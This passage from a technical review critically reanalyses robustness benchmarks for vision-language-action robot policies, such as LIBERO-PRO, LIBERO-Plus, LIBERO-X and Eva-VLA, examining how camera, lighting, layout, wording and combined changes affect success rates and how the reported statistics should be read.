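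Neither measure is standard. Xie and colleagues report the absolute difference, while Pumacay and colleagues rank models on their leaderboard by percentage change. A benchmark should report both success rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

The choice affected how Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) interpreted some of their results in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They took lighting and texture changes from KitchenShift and Factor World, added one, three or nine distractors, and compared 15 pretrained image encoders in ten simulated tasks. R3M and VIP, both designed for robots, did best in the training conditions. Under the changes, DINO, a network trained only on ImageNet's ordinary photographs, beat all the robot encoders they compared it with, except in one of the two distractor tests. Burns and colleagues point out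 that this test averages success over the number of distractors, which favours models that start with a high success rate. Several of the networks trained on ordinary photographs had a smaller drop in success than R3M and VIP as distractors were added.

### The check against a real robot

To test whether drops in success in simulation resemble those on a real robot, Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of their tasks with 3D-printed objects. The tasks were pushing a block, placing a chess piece, fitting a square peg and scooping up a cube with a spatula. They trained one PerAct model on five real demonstrations per task and another in simulation, and tested both in three runs of ten episodes. They report an average $R^2$ of 0.614 between simulated and real success, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. $R^2$ was between 0.46 and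 0.52 for object colour, table texture and camera pose, and between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven other factors.

These $R^2$ values don't show whether a new table colour reduces success by the same proportion on the real robot as in simulation. Pumacay and colleagues calculated $R^2$ separately for each factor, with one data point per task and run. If pushing a block is easy both in simulation and on the real robot, and fitting a peg is hard in both, $R^2$ will be high whatever effect the factor has.

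A direct comparison of success rates is better evidence. The real and simulated models' success rates differed by 6.67 points in the nominal condition, and by less than 5 points under new object textures, light colours, table colours, table textures and distractors. The results agreed less well for other factors. On the real robot, changing the object's colour cut success by 82.6%, while changing the object's size raised success slightly.

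A further experiment compared staged combinations of visual changes with three naturally cluttered scenes (a workbench, a dining table and a study table). The paper reports a "significant correlation", with $R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.83 for two of the three pairs. However, the published results of the individual runs show that both correlations are negative, with higher success in the staged runs corresponding to lower success in the natural ones. There is also no obvious reason to pair the first run in one scene with the first run in the other, so the averages are more useful. Success averaged 24%, 64% and 36% in the staged scenes and 12%, 46% and 20% in the matching natural ones. The staged tests gave the correct order for the three combinations but overestimated success in the natural scenes by 12 to 18 percentage points.

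### Generated scenes for early VLA policies

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to policies they class as VLA models: three versions of RT-1, its successor RT-1-X, two sizes of Octo, and OpenVLA. Of these, only OpenVLA is built on a pretrained vision-language model. They adapted fuzzing, a software-testing technique that generates random inputs to find failures, so that they didn't have to design scenes by hand. Their program picks the objects, places them at random at least 15 cm apart, and can add distractors, change the light intensity or move the camera. It generated 18,604 scenes for SIMPLER, a simulator whose images are designed to resemble those from real cameras.

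The seven policies did poorly even with lighting and cameras unaltered. Across 1,000 scenes per task, they averaged 12.8% success at picking up an object, 6.0% at moving one object near another, and about 1% at placing an object on or in another. Average success at picking up fell from 17.3% with no distractors to 8.3% with four. Distractors that resembled the target, such as another brand of drink can, lowered success no more than others did, but there were so few successes that a difference could easily have gone undetected. Replacing the objects with ones absent from training reduced average success at picking up to 3.3%.

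Wang and colleagues tested lighting and camera pose by repeating each scene from the 1,434 successful rollouts, three times with a random change. The light became up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. The camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5 degrees about each axis. On average, 61.3% of the scenes still succeeded under new lighting and 34.0% with a moved camera. Brightening did more harm than dimming. About 40% of scenes still succeeded at over eight times the normal intensity, compared with about 60% at less than a fifth of it.

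Wang and colleagues repeated only successful trials and report no repeats without a change, so these percentages are not ratios to nominal in the earlier sense. Suppose a policy acts partly at random and has a 30% chance of success in every scene. If a tester repeated only its successes and changed nothing, about 30% of them would succeed again, and the policy would appear to have lost 70% of its ability.

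Another problem with the lighting result is that the new lighting may not have taken effect in the task of moving one object near another. OpenVLA repeated all 127 of its successes in all three reruns of that task, which is surprising for a policy that had failed in 87% of the original scenes. Two versions of RT-1 also repeated all their successes. When picking up objects under the same range of lighting, OpenVLA kept only 21 of 59 successes. Octo did lose most of its successes in the moving task, but it samples its actions at random and could lose some on any rerun. In the pick-up task, where the lighting clearly mattered, 45% of the scenes still succeeded under new lighting and 41% with a moved camera. VLATest is therefore weak evidence that moving the camera does more harm than changing the light, though it does show that moving the camera a few centimetres can make many previously successful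 rollouts fail.

### What the early tests left out

Most of these tests had few severity levels. In THE COLOSSEUM, each factor has a single range or set of values, and the reported average mixes barely visible changes with strong ones, so it can't show whether a policy declines gradually or fails suddenly at some strength. By contrast, the later *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) has three fixed levels. For instance, the lights are set to 80%, 60% and 40% of normal intensity, and the camera is turned by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees. The levels were set from rendered images and validity checks before any policy was tested. Camera shifts use the same random direction at all three levels, so only their size changes.

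The main experiments also did not test for a spatial prior. Xie et al. and Pumacay et al. varied the objects' positions in both training and testing, and treated this variation as part of the nominal condition. Neither group deliberately moved an object to a part of the table where it had never been in training.

Testers also made each change to the scene or camera before the rollout began and kept it constant throughout. Even with unusual lighting or viewpoints, the policy still received a complete, up-to-date image from every camera at every reading, and the images agreed with each other and with the arm's true position. The frozen and delayed images that *LIBERO-VPro* introduced in September 2026 break these conditions during the run.

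## LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus: near-perfect scores retested, October 2025

In October 2025, LIBERO-PRO (Zhou et al.) and LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) moved objects to positions that never appeared in the training demonstrations. Both also changed the appearance of the scene and the wording of the instruction, but kept LIBERO's basic tasks and success checker.

### What LIBERO-PRO changes

LIBERO-PRO has five conditions:

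- **Object:** the objects get a new colour, texture or size but stay in their usual places.
- **Position:** the objects start in a different region of the workspace.
- **Wording:** the instruction is a paraphrase, such as "grab the bottle" for "pick up the bottle".
- **Task:** the instruction names a different object or action, and the success condition changes to match. Every object and action occurs somewhere in the training data.
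- **Environment:** the task takes place in another of LIBERO's five settings.

Zhou and colleagues ran the usual 50 rollouts per task. Averaging their results over the four suites gives these success rates, in percent:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Object | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Environment | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Position | 0 | under 1 | 21 |
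| Task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first policy Zhou and colleagues tested was probably OpenVLA-OFT rather than the original OpenVLA. Its nominal score of 97% matches OpenVLA-OFT's and is about 20 points above the original's usual average.

With the objects moved, this policy failed in all 2,000 rollouts and π0 succeeded in about ten. π0.5 succeeded in 21% of rollouts, but on most tasks it succeeded either nearly every time or never. On LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded in 88% to 98% of rollouts on four tasks and in none on the other six. Fifty rollouts with an object in the same new region are closer to one test repeated 50 times than to 50 different tests, so a few lucky or unlucky choices of region could change the average a lot. Some of the altered tasks may also have been impossible for the robot, but at least 15 of the 40 were possible, because π0.5 completed each of them at least once.

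Zhou and colleagues also varied how far the objects moved. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5's did not until 0.4. The simulator works in metres, so 0.2 units is probably 20 cm. That is four times the width of the square in which LIBERO's example bowl starts, though Zhou and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to small changes. The policies failed to extend what they had learned to new parts of the table, which is a serious weakness, but this doesn't mean that they fail when an object moves only slightly.

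Results in the new environments depend heavily on the task suite, so the 68% average doesn't represent any single suite well. OpenVLA kept 98% success on LIBERO-Goal but dropped from 99% to zero on LIBERO-Object. The LIBERO-Object tasks were still possible in the new environments, since π0.5 reached 73% on them.

LIBERO-PRO scores are not always comparable between papers. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), for instance, reports 20 rollouts per task instead of 50 and averages four conditions, leaving out the environment condition.

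### What the arm did when the target was gone

A success rate of zero doesn't show how a policy failed, since the policy might have found the moved object but failed to grasp it. To check, Zhou and colleagues compared the arm's paths after moving the target, replacing it with an unrelated object, removing it, or turning the instruction into nonsense. The paths stayed nearly the same in all four cases.

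In one of their examples, the task is to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they instead changed the instruction to "xxx", it still picked up the dressing.

The arm made almost the same movement when the target was removed and there was nothing to grasp. This rules out a policy that looks for any object and grasps it, which the soup example alone would fit. The path also stayed the same after a displacement, so clumsy grasping is unlikely to have caused those failures. These rollouts are illustrative, with no count of how often each behaviour occurred.

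Zhou and colleagues interpret this behaviour as rote memorisation of action sequences. In another of their examples, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. Memorisation could explain this failure, but the policy may also have failed because it had never learned to continue after completing a task. Experiments with LIBERO-Plus contradict the memorisation explanation if it means that policies replay a fixed movement regardless of what the cameras show.

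### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues published the final version of LIBERO-Plus at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. They divide seven factors into what they count as 21 components, although their supplement lists only 20:

- **Layout:** extra objects, drawn from a set of 416, or a new position and orientation for the target.
- **Camera:** a third-person camera up to twice as far from the scene, swung around it, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees on the spot.
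- **Arm:** different starting joint angles.
- **Wording:** added chatter, descriptions in place of object names, or instructions that require more reasoning.
- **Light:** a change in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- **Background:** a new texture for the room or the work surface, with 950 textures available for the room.
- **Noise:** motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog, or distortion as if through textured glass.

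Their program generated 500 altered tasks for each factor in each suite, so every success rate in the table below should come from about 2,000 tasks, with a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The table shows success rates for seven of the ten policies, in percent. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs compressed action codes. The last row shows the average drop across all ten policies, in percentage points.

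| Policy | None | Camera | Arm | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
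| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| Average loss, ten policies | – | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

Moving the camera hurt performance the most and changing the background hurt it the least, as on Xie and colleagues' real robot. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for a camera turned by a few degrees but not for one at twice its normal distance. Their sample images include a camera swung 74 degrees around the scene, whereas VLATest moved the camera by at most 5 cm.

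Policies with similar scores on the unaltered tasks can have very different weaknesses. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by two points on those tasks but by 55 with a moved camera. π0 and π0-FAST share much of their design, but π0-FAST scores about 50 points higher with a moved camera. Fei and colleagues credit the robustness of both to diverse training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since π0 did worse than most of the policies after camera and arm changes.

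The camera column also overstates the robustness of policies with a wrist camera, because the test moves only the third-person camera. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7% with its wrist camera still showing the view it had in training. For the version without a wrist camera, it was 16.8%.

The layout results differ sharply from LIBERO-PRO's. π0 succeeded in 70.4% of the layout tasks here and in almost none of LIBERO-PRO's position tasks. Part of the reason is that only some of the layout tasks move the target. If half did, and the extra objects in the other half cost π0 nothing, its success rate with a moved target would have been about

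$$2 \times 70.4 - 94.2 = 46.6\%.$$

This is still far from zero. The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap is that LIBERO-Plus moves objects shorter distances, so any claim that a policy can't handle moved objects should state how far they were moved.

### Difficulty defined by which policies succeed

After the single-factor experiments, Fei and colleagues reduced the 14,000 generated tasks to a fixed benchmark of 10,030 by removing those that all or most of their policies had solved and balancing the components. They sorted the remaining tasks into five levels by how many of four reference policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) succeeded. All four solved each Level 1 task, three solved each Level 2 task, and none solved any Level 5 task.

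Counting how many policies solve each task puts every factor on one scale, even though a change measured in degrees can't be compared directly with an amount of blur. It also identifies the tasks that every policy solves, and a benchmark full of those can't separate good policies from better ones.

But these levels are not severity levels. Two tasks with the same camera angle can be at Level 1 and Level 5 if one involves an easy grasp and the other a difficult one. A policy's results by level therefore can't show how far a camera can move before the policy fails. (Confusingly, Fei and colleagues also use the labels L1 to L5 for five physical strengths of blur and fog.)

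The reference policies' average success rate falls across the levels by definition. At level $k$ it is $(5-k)/4$, or 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, whatever the changes were. Only the curves of the other six policies contain new information, and even among these, RIPT-VLA is a further-trained version of OpenVLA-OFT and probably fails on many of the same tasks.

Chance affects the levels too. Suppose each reference policy has a 50% chance of solving a task and attempts it once. The task then has a $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$ chance of ending up at Level 1 and the same chance of ending up at Level 5. On a second run, the reference policies would solve some Level 5 tasks and fail some Level 1 tasks. Level 5 may also contain tasks that no policy could solve, for instance because the target is hidden from view, and four failures aren't enough to tell these from tasks that are merely hard.

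The weakest reference policy limits how many tasks can be at Level 1. UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the benchmark's camera tasks, so at most 1.8% of them can be at Level 1, even if the other three policies solved many more. The same 10,030 tasks would have different levels with a different set of reference policies.

Filtering by success also affects the overall score. The benchmark kept 80% of the camera tasks but only 54% of the background tasks, and the total counts every remaining task equally. OpenVLA-OFT's total is 69.6%, while the plain average of its seven results before filtering is 72.9%. The difference is small, but the total does not measure the probability that a policy handles a randomly chosen change.

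### Ignoring an input and being robust to it

A small drop in score can mean that a policy handles a change well or, as with the masked bowl in *LIBERO-VPro*, that it ignores the input. The difference hardly matters for the background, which a policy should ignore, but ignoring the instruction or the target's position is a flaw rather than a sign of robustness.

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, which introduces the LIBERO-Gen benchmark, calls the undesirable case "spurious invariance" and finds it in high-scoring policies that fail after trivial changes to the surroundings. To distinguish it from real robustness, researchers must remove the input or change it so that the correct action also changes. Fei and colleagues did both in follow-up experiments.

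**Added objects and a moved target.** Five policies, including π0 and UniVLA, lost little success when extra objects surrounded the target. They may recognise the target among other objects, or they may reach for its usual place without searching. Moving the target distinguishes between these explanations, and success then dropped significantly. Clutter therefore can't explain these policies' layout failures. A moved target also requires a different arm movement, so low success alone doesn't prove that a policy looked in the wrong place. The unchanged arm paths that Zhou and colleagues reported are better evidence for that.

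**Black images.** Several policies lost only about ten points under new lighting, which might have meant that they were barely using their cameras. Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames for three policies, and success fell to nearly zero. This rules out blind replay of a memorised movement, which would have worked just as well in the dark. (A black frame is also an input that the policies never met in training, so some of the collapse may come from its strangeness and not from the missing information.)

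With only the third-person view black, the same three policies succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts, so they didn't need a view of the whole workspace in about half of them. They may have relied on the spatial prior until the wrist camera showed the target, or found the target in the wrist image from the start. This test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating it with the object moved would.

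The results with black frames and displaced targets suggest a more limited kind of memorisation than Zhou and colleagues describe. The policies seem to use the images to recognise a familiar scene and adjust a learned movement, but not to find an object wherever it is on the table.

Fei and colleagues attribute the small lighting losses to the wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less with the light. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT are the best comparison because they differ mainly in that camera. New lighting lowered scores by 11.3 points with the wrist camera and 27.1 without it, so the camera helps on average.

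The results by suite, which come from the filtered benchmark, are less uniform:

| Success under new lighting (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With wrist camera | 98.3 | 73.7 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Without wrist camera | 88.4 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 46.0 |

Most of the wrist camera's benefit comes from the long tasks, and on Object the version without it did better. Fei and colleagues also point to OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera and lost 72, 57 and 50 points under new lighting. OpenVLA-OFT lost 27 points without its wrist camera, so the missing camera can explain only part of the other models' larger losses.

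**Blank instructions.** Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.6 points on average but had almost no effect on Object, where the policy still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the policy understands the new wording, it picks out keywords, or it ignores the instruction. Some of their rewordings replace the keywords, as in "propel the flat surface used for holding food" for pushing a plate. They then deleted the instruction, and success on Object hardly changed. The policy can't have relied on language in that test, so the scene in that suite must be enough for it to identify which object to pick up.

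They report a significant loss only on Long, which is hard to reconcile with the design of LIBERO-Goal. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy without an instruction can't know which one to do and should choose correctly about one time in ten. Rewording the instruction alone reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on Goal to 53.2%, which also suggests that it uses the instruction there.

**Replaced goals.** Testing with a blank instruction can't rule out that the policy follows instructions when it gets them and otherwise falls back on the usual task. Fei and colleagues therefore asked for a different object in the same Object scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success condition to match. Success fell almost to zero. In the rollouts they examined, the policy usually carried out the original task, picking up the soup when the instruction asked for butter.

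Their conclusion that the policies ignore language is too general. On LIBERO-Object, where each scene goes with one instruction in training, a policy can reach a low training error without using the words. On LIBERO-Goal it needs the words to do so, and OpenVLA-OFT's nominal score there is also close to 100%. The policy appears to have learned to use the instruction where the demonstrations made it necessary. The demonstrations also gave it little need to use the position of the bowl, which hardly varies within any task.

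### Whether fine-tuning causes the brittleness

One objection is that none of these tests evaluates a pretrained VLA model by itself. *VLAFlow* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers fine-tune the model on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and then test it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. These demonstrations are so uniform that fine-tuning on them may destroy robustness the model already had.

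The available evidence is indirect because the direct test, running the altered tasks before fine-tuning, is rarely possible. A pretrained policy usually can't do even the unaltered tasks at that stage. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Intention to Execution* that such policies work without fine-tuning only if the robot, the camera position and the way of encoding actions closely resemble those in training.

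Some of it supports the objection. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) starts from a policy trained on 117 LIBERO tasks and fine-tunes it on one new task. The policy improved on the new task but got worse at its other tasks, and it performed much worse on small variations of the new task than on the task itself. Carefully tuning the learning rate and training length did not remove this gap.

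If fine-tuning erases useful knowledge, limiting how much it changes the network should help. *MAPS* (2025) tests this by keeping parts of the network close to the pretrained vision-language model during robot training. With this constraint, policies trained only on LIBERO-90 improved by 6% to 10% on suites they had not seen, a much smaller change than the losses caused by moving the camera.

Fang and colleagues compared two ways of training π0. One version started from the released π0 checkpoint, which had already learned from a large collection of robot data. The other started from PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, with no earlier robot training. The researchers then trained both on BridgeV2, a large set of robot demonstrations, and tested them on 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, distractors and reworded instructions, using 72 rollouts per task.

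The version of π0 without earlier robot training did better, with an average success rate of 48.9% against 30.4%. It also did better on the original tasks (68.1% against 47.6%), so most of its lead does not come from robustness. It kept 72% of its original success rate, while the other version kept 64%. Earlier robot training did not make π0 more robust in this experiment, though poorly chosen fine-tuning settings could also explain this.

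They also found signs that robot training damages a model's ability to use language. PaliGemma could answer simple questions about the instructions and objects before that training, but the fine-tuned π0's success rate fell from 46.5% to 22.2% when an instruction also mentioned an object to leave alone. Adding paraphrased instructions to the training data did not prevent a similar drop.

Fang and colleagues recorded how often the gripper came close to the right object, whether or not the grasp succeeded. On the original tasks, the fine-tuned π0 came close in 99.0% of rollouts and completed the task in 47.6%. With unfamiliar objects to pick up, the rates were 93.8% and 49.3%. The unfamiliar objects therefore did not cause the difference between the two rates, although Fang and colleagues describe it as a gap between intention and action under unfamiliar conditions. A better example of such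 a gap is the test with an unfamiliar object to place things on, where the gripper came close to the right object in every rollout but success fell to 24.4%.

π0 shares its design with the policy that failed on LIBERO-PRO, but after training on BridgeV2, its gripper usually went to the right object. This suggests that the failures with moved objects come at least partly from LIBERO's narrow demonstrations rather than from the design. The comparison is loose because Fang and colleagues did not deliberately move objects outside the trained area. They also did not vary lighting, texture or camera position, so their results provide no evidence about the largest losses in LIBERO-Plus.

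*TBD-VLA* (2026) gives stronger evidence about those losses, and it supports the opposite conclusion. It compares one policy on LIBERO-Plus with and without large-scale pretraining. Pretraining raised success by about 58 points under camera changes, 28 under noise and 25 under reworded instructions. Without it, average success under camera changes was about 29%. If both versions had the same LIBERO fine-tuning, as the comparison implies, then much of what the policy learned in pretraining survived, and narrow fine-tuning doesn't inevitably make a policy fail when the camera moves.

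π0.5's results on LIBERO-PRO fit this too. It fine-tuned on the same kind of data as π0 but had broader training beforehand, and it succeeded in 21% of the position tasks where π0 had almost no success. *APT* (2026), which pretrains the part of the network that produces actions, reports 63.1% on LIBERO-Plus with a changed arm pose, against the 6.0% that Fei and colleagues measured for π0. The two policies differ in other ways, so pretraining may not deserve all the credit.

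Fine-tuning data also matters. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), π0.5 became about 32 points more robust to combined changes after fine-tuning on demonstrations chosen to address its weaknesses. Xie and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on a narrower set of demonstrations reduced robustness.

The objection is therefore right that a low LIBERO-Plus score doesn't by itself show that the pretrained model is weak. But fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because policies with different pretraining differ greatly after similar fine-tuning. The low scores also still matter in practice, since someone who buys a robot arm and records 50 demonstrations per task with a fixed camera will end up with a fine-tuned policy much like the ones that failed these tests.

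## Combined, worst-case and mid-run changes, late 2025 to mid-2026

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus mostly apply one change before a run starts, with a value drawn from a fixed range. In real use, someone may both move the camera and cover the table, or an object may slip out of the gripper while the robot is carrying it. From September 2025 onwards, researchers also tested combinations of changes, searched for the conditions under which policies perform worst, and disturbed the scene while the arm was moving.

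### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues measured whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects predict. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ with only the first, $s_{01}$ with only the second, and $s_{11}$ with both. Suppose a tester does equally many runs in each of the four conditions and keeps only the successful ones. The compositionality gap is the share of these successes that had both changes, minus the product of the shares that had each change:

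$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S},\qquad S=s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}.$$

In statistical terms, this is the covariance between the two changes among successful runs. Putting both terms over $S^2$ and cancelling leaves

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the gap has the same sign as $s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}$. The gap is zero when $s_{11}=s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, so each change cuts success by the same fraction whether or not the other is present. It is negative when success under both changes is lower than this value.

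For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of nominal runs, 60% with a moved camera, 80% with image noise and 35% with both. If the losses multiplied, the last rate would be 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.97, or 49.5%. The gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{0.35\times0.97-0.60\times0.80}{2.72^2}=\frac{-0.1405}{7.40}\approx-0.019.$$

This small number means a shortfall of 14.5 percentage points, so the expected and observed success rates are easier to interpret than the gap.

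Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on six factors and all 15 pairs of them, with 2,000 trials each. They left out reworded instructions because the policy partly ignores language. The table shows success rates in percent. The numbers in brackets are the rates expected if losses multiply, based on the policy's nominal success rate of 97.1%.

| | Alone | With layout | With background | With light | With camera | With arm pose |
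|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 72 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Background | 86 | 57 (63) | – | – | – | – |
| Light | 82 | 57 (61) | 67 (73) | – | – | – |
| Camera | 57 | 36 (42) | 38 (51) | 40 (48) | – | – |
| Arm pose | 39 | 24 (29) | 30 (35) | 30 (33) | 19 (23) | – |
| Noise | 72 | 45 (53) | 51 (63) | 54 (60) | 37 (42) | 22 (29) |

Scores were lower than expected for every pair of changes, by 3 to 13 points and by 6.6 on average. The largest shortfall came from combining a new background with a moved camera. A new background lowered the score by 11 points with the camera in its usual place and by 20 with the camera moved. This may be because a camera further from the table shows more of the room. Changing the background had the smallest effect in the single-change tests, so this loss would have been hard to predict from them.

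A chi-squared test for interaction gave $p<0.05$ for 12 of the 15 pairs. This test is too conservative because it uses the success counts but ignores that each comes from a fixed 2,000 trials. Accounting for the trials, and treating them as independent, gives $p<0.05$ for all 15 pairs. The smallest shortfalls are still somewhat doubtful, because the choice of altered tasks can shift a rate by several points. Success with a new background alone was 86% here and 92% in the earlier single-factor runs.

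The result also depends on the rule for combining losses. If losses in percentage points are added, eight of the 15 pairs do better than expected. Multiplication is a more sensible baseline, because addition works poorly for large losses. It predicts a success rate below zero for a moved camera with a new arm pose, where the policy achieved 19%. Differences between tasks should make pairs do better than multiplication predicts, because the policy tends to succeed at easy tasks under both changes. The shortfalls are therefore good evidence that some changes make each other worse.

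Fei and colleagues attribute the interaction to entangled internal representations, but success rates can't establish that. A simpler mechanism, errors that add up, would have the same effect. For example, if a grasp tolerates an aiming error of 2 cm and each change shifts the hand 1.5 cm in the same direction, the policy succeeds with either change alone but fails with both.

Xie and colleagues' real-robot tests of paired changes were too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

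### Adding changes level by level

The fixed LIBERO-Plus benchmark tests its factors separately and uses model results to define difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise both choices in *LIBERO-X*. LIBERO-X has five levels, each adding a change to those in the level below. The researchers trained five policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T-N1.5) on their own 2,520 demonstrations and ran ten trials per task.

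| Level | What it adds | π0.5 (%) | Average of five (%) | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2 | 39.4 | – | – |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2 | 29.6 | 9.8 | 25% |
| 3 | Swapped positions, extra objects | 36.0 | 17.0 | 12.7 | 43% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 24.1 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 32% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 28% |

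By Level 5 the policies had few successes left, and rewording removed 28% of them, a slightly larger share than the bigger shifts in position removed at Level 2. Wang and colleagues call the loss from rewording modest, but the same proportional loss at Level 1 would have been about 11 points. The points lost at each level of a cumulative test depend on the level's place in the order, so they are a poor guide to which change is hardest.

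Tasks within a level can also differ widely in difficulty. At Level 4, the policies averaged 14.3% on tasks with confusingly similar objects, not far below their Level 3 average, but only 2.4% on tasks with unseen objects. The unseen objects seem to account for most of the drop from Level 3.

The 39.4% at Level 1 is not comparable with the scores near 97% on LIBERO, so the difference can't be attributed to small shifts. LIBERO-X has about four demonstrations per task, compared with LIBERO's 50, and limits each attempt to 1.1 times the average human time. Success kept rising as Wang and colleagues extended the limit to about 1.3 times, so some attempts failed because the policy ran out of time.

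They also report that OpenVLA-OFT reached only 0.9% at Level 1 after training on more than 20,000 LIBERO-Plus recordings, against 29.0% after training on the LIBERO-X demonstrations. They attribute the difference to the more varied movements in their data. However, the Level 1 scenes closely resemble the LIBERO-X training scenes, so only the second policy had trained on scenes like those in the test.

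VLA-Arena, a benchmark from December 2025, applies difficulty levels to a wider range of tasks. *LoopVLA* (2026) describes it as 170 tasks in 11 suites, covering safety, distractors, extrapolation to new task combinations and long sequences of actions. Each suite has three levels, and in the official protocol policies train only on the easiest, L0. Testers can therefore see how success in each suite changes with distance from the training tasks. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports success rates for π0.5 of about 69% on L0, 38% on L1 and 26% on L2.

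A higher level isn't always harder for a given policy. StellaVLA, which receives one demonstration of the test task along with its usual inputs, scored 64% at L0 and 84% at L2 in the suite on task workflows. On long sequences, every policy scored near zero at L1 and L2, so those levels can't be used to compare policies. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey, warns that many benchmarks make the task more complex and the scene more varied at the same time, which makes the cause of a drop in performance unclear. A VLA-Arena score may also not measure robustness. *LoopVLA*, for instance, trains and tests only on L0.

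### The average condition and the worst one

All these success rates are averages over the conditions that a tester happened to include. If $f(c)$ is the failure rate under condition $c$, and $p$ describes how often the tester draws each condition, a test on random samples estimates the first of these quantities and a worst-case search looks for the second:

$$\bar f=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[f(c)],\qquad f^*=\max_c f(c).$$

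A policy's average and worst-case failure rates can be far apart. If a policy always fails when a lamp stands in one particular 1% of its possible positions, those positions add at most one percentage point to the average failure rate, and 50 random draws have a 61% chance of missing all of them ($0.99^{50}\approx0.61$).

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared random sampling with an automated search on LIBERO. The tests varied object orientation, the position and strength of a light, and the position of an ordinary image, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. The search tried conditions in simulation and concentrated on those that made tasks fail. It was meant to find weaknesses before deployment and supply training data to address them. The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over the four suites, with the random-sampling result first.

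| Policy | Nominal | Object orientation | Lighting | Surface pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56 / 83 | 38 / 63 | 33 / 71 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42 / 68 | 26 / 48 | 21 / 56 |
| UniVLA | 7.3 | 50 / 88 | 13 / 35 | 14 / 64 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35 / 86 | 5 / 12 | 12 / 46 |

Random surface patterns raised π0.5's failure rate by 8 percentage points, and the patterns that the search found raised it by 42. UniVLA failed less often than OpenVLA-OFT with random patterns but more often with searched ones, so the search can also reverse a ranking. π0.5 failed in only 12% of runs under the lighting changes that the search found, which is better evidence of robustness than its 5% failure rate under random lighting.

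The failure rate under random changes predicts how often a robot will fail only if the robot meets those conditions about as often as the test drew them. The failure rate under searched changes shows that harmful conditions exist within the permitted range. It is a lower bound on the worst case, since the search may have missed something worse, and it doesn't show how often a robot would meet such conditions. The abstract of *Eva-VLA* gives the searched figure for OpenVLA, which fails in over 90% of long tasks across the three types of change. The random average is 63%, and the policy already fails in 46% of these tasks without any change.

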